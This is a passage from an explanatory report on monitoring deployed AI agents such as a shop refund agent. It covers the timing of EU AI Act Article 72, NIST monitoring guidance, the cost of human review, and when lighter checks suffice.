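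A shop's refund agent almost certainly falls outside this rule. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists employment, education, law enforcement, migration, access to essential services and justice among the high-risk areas. The rule would probably cover an agent that screens job applicants, even if it ran on the same model as the refund agent.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, postponed the Act's rules that classify systems as high-risk and set their requirements. These rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for areas such as employment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 72 is in a different chapter, which the regulation did not postpone, so it has formally applied since 2 August 2026. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI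 systems"* interprets the law this way for AI in regulated products.

The article has little practical effect yet, because it obliges providers to check compliance with requirements that don't apply until 2027 or 2028. Systems already on the market by those dates come under the Act only if their design changes significantly afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. An agent's model and tools change often, so its provider may not keep that exemption for long. The European Commission has until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance on monitoring plans, including a voluntary template. A provider of a recruitment agent would be wise to start keeping records before then.

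Companies can also face claims under ordinary law. Pan and colleagues cite *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a case about a chatbot that gave wrong information on bereavement fares.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes guidance that is voluntary for private companies. Its most relevant report, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), draws on three workshops and 87 papers and sorts monitoring into six categories: whether the system works as intended, whether its service is dependable, how people interact with it, security, compliance and large-scale effects on society. The refund scorecard covers the first category well but has almost nothing on security.

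Rao and colleagues set no rules and describe best practices as still at an early stage. Their open questions include who should monitor and how often. However, a White House budget office memorandum, M-25-21, sets continuous-monitoring requirements for federal agencies.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents draft voluntary practices for testing models and agents. Its *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) presents a draft method for designing an evaluation around a particular use. Comments on the TEVV-Athlon draft closed on 6 October 2026.

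### Costs, and when a lighter system is enough

If a reviewer costs $40 an hour, the 27 to 67 hours of weekly review cost roughly $1,100 to $2,700, compared with $3,000 to run the agent. Each full offline comparison of two versions adds 3,000 runs, or about $900. A fault that misdirects 2% of refunds averaging $60 would cost up to $12,000 a week, so finding it one week sooner could pay for at least four weeks of review.

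Tests also save time when a new model comes out. Anthropic says that teams with a good set of tests can upgrade in days, while others face weeks of testing. This is plausible, though Anthropic gives no figures to support it.

Much of this system is useless to a shop with 100 refund requests a week. Five per cent of its traffic is five runs, and a 4% failure rate produces about four failures a week, too few for a calibration chart or a corrected AI judge. The shop would do better with 20 to 50 offline tasks, a program that blocks forbidden refunds, and a person who reads every complaint and ten random runs. Reading the ten runs takes 1 to 3.5 hours. After a prompt change, staff can approve every refund for the first week instead of running a staged release.

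An agent needs close checking when a single mistake is expensive, even if it handles few cases. If it prepares ten large insurance payments a week, a person should check all ten. An agent that only suggests help pages can manage with a few tests and a monthly look at its conversations, even if it handles thousands a day. If the shop later lets that agent pay refunds, the agent will need the payment limits and a protected log from the first day.
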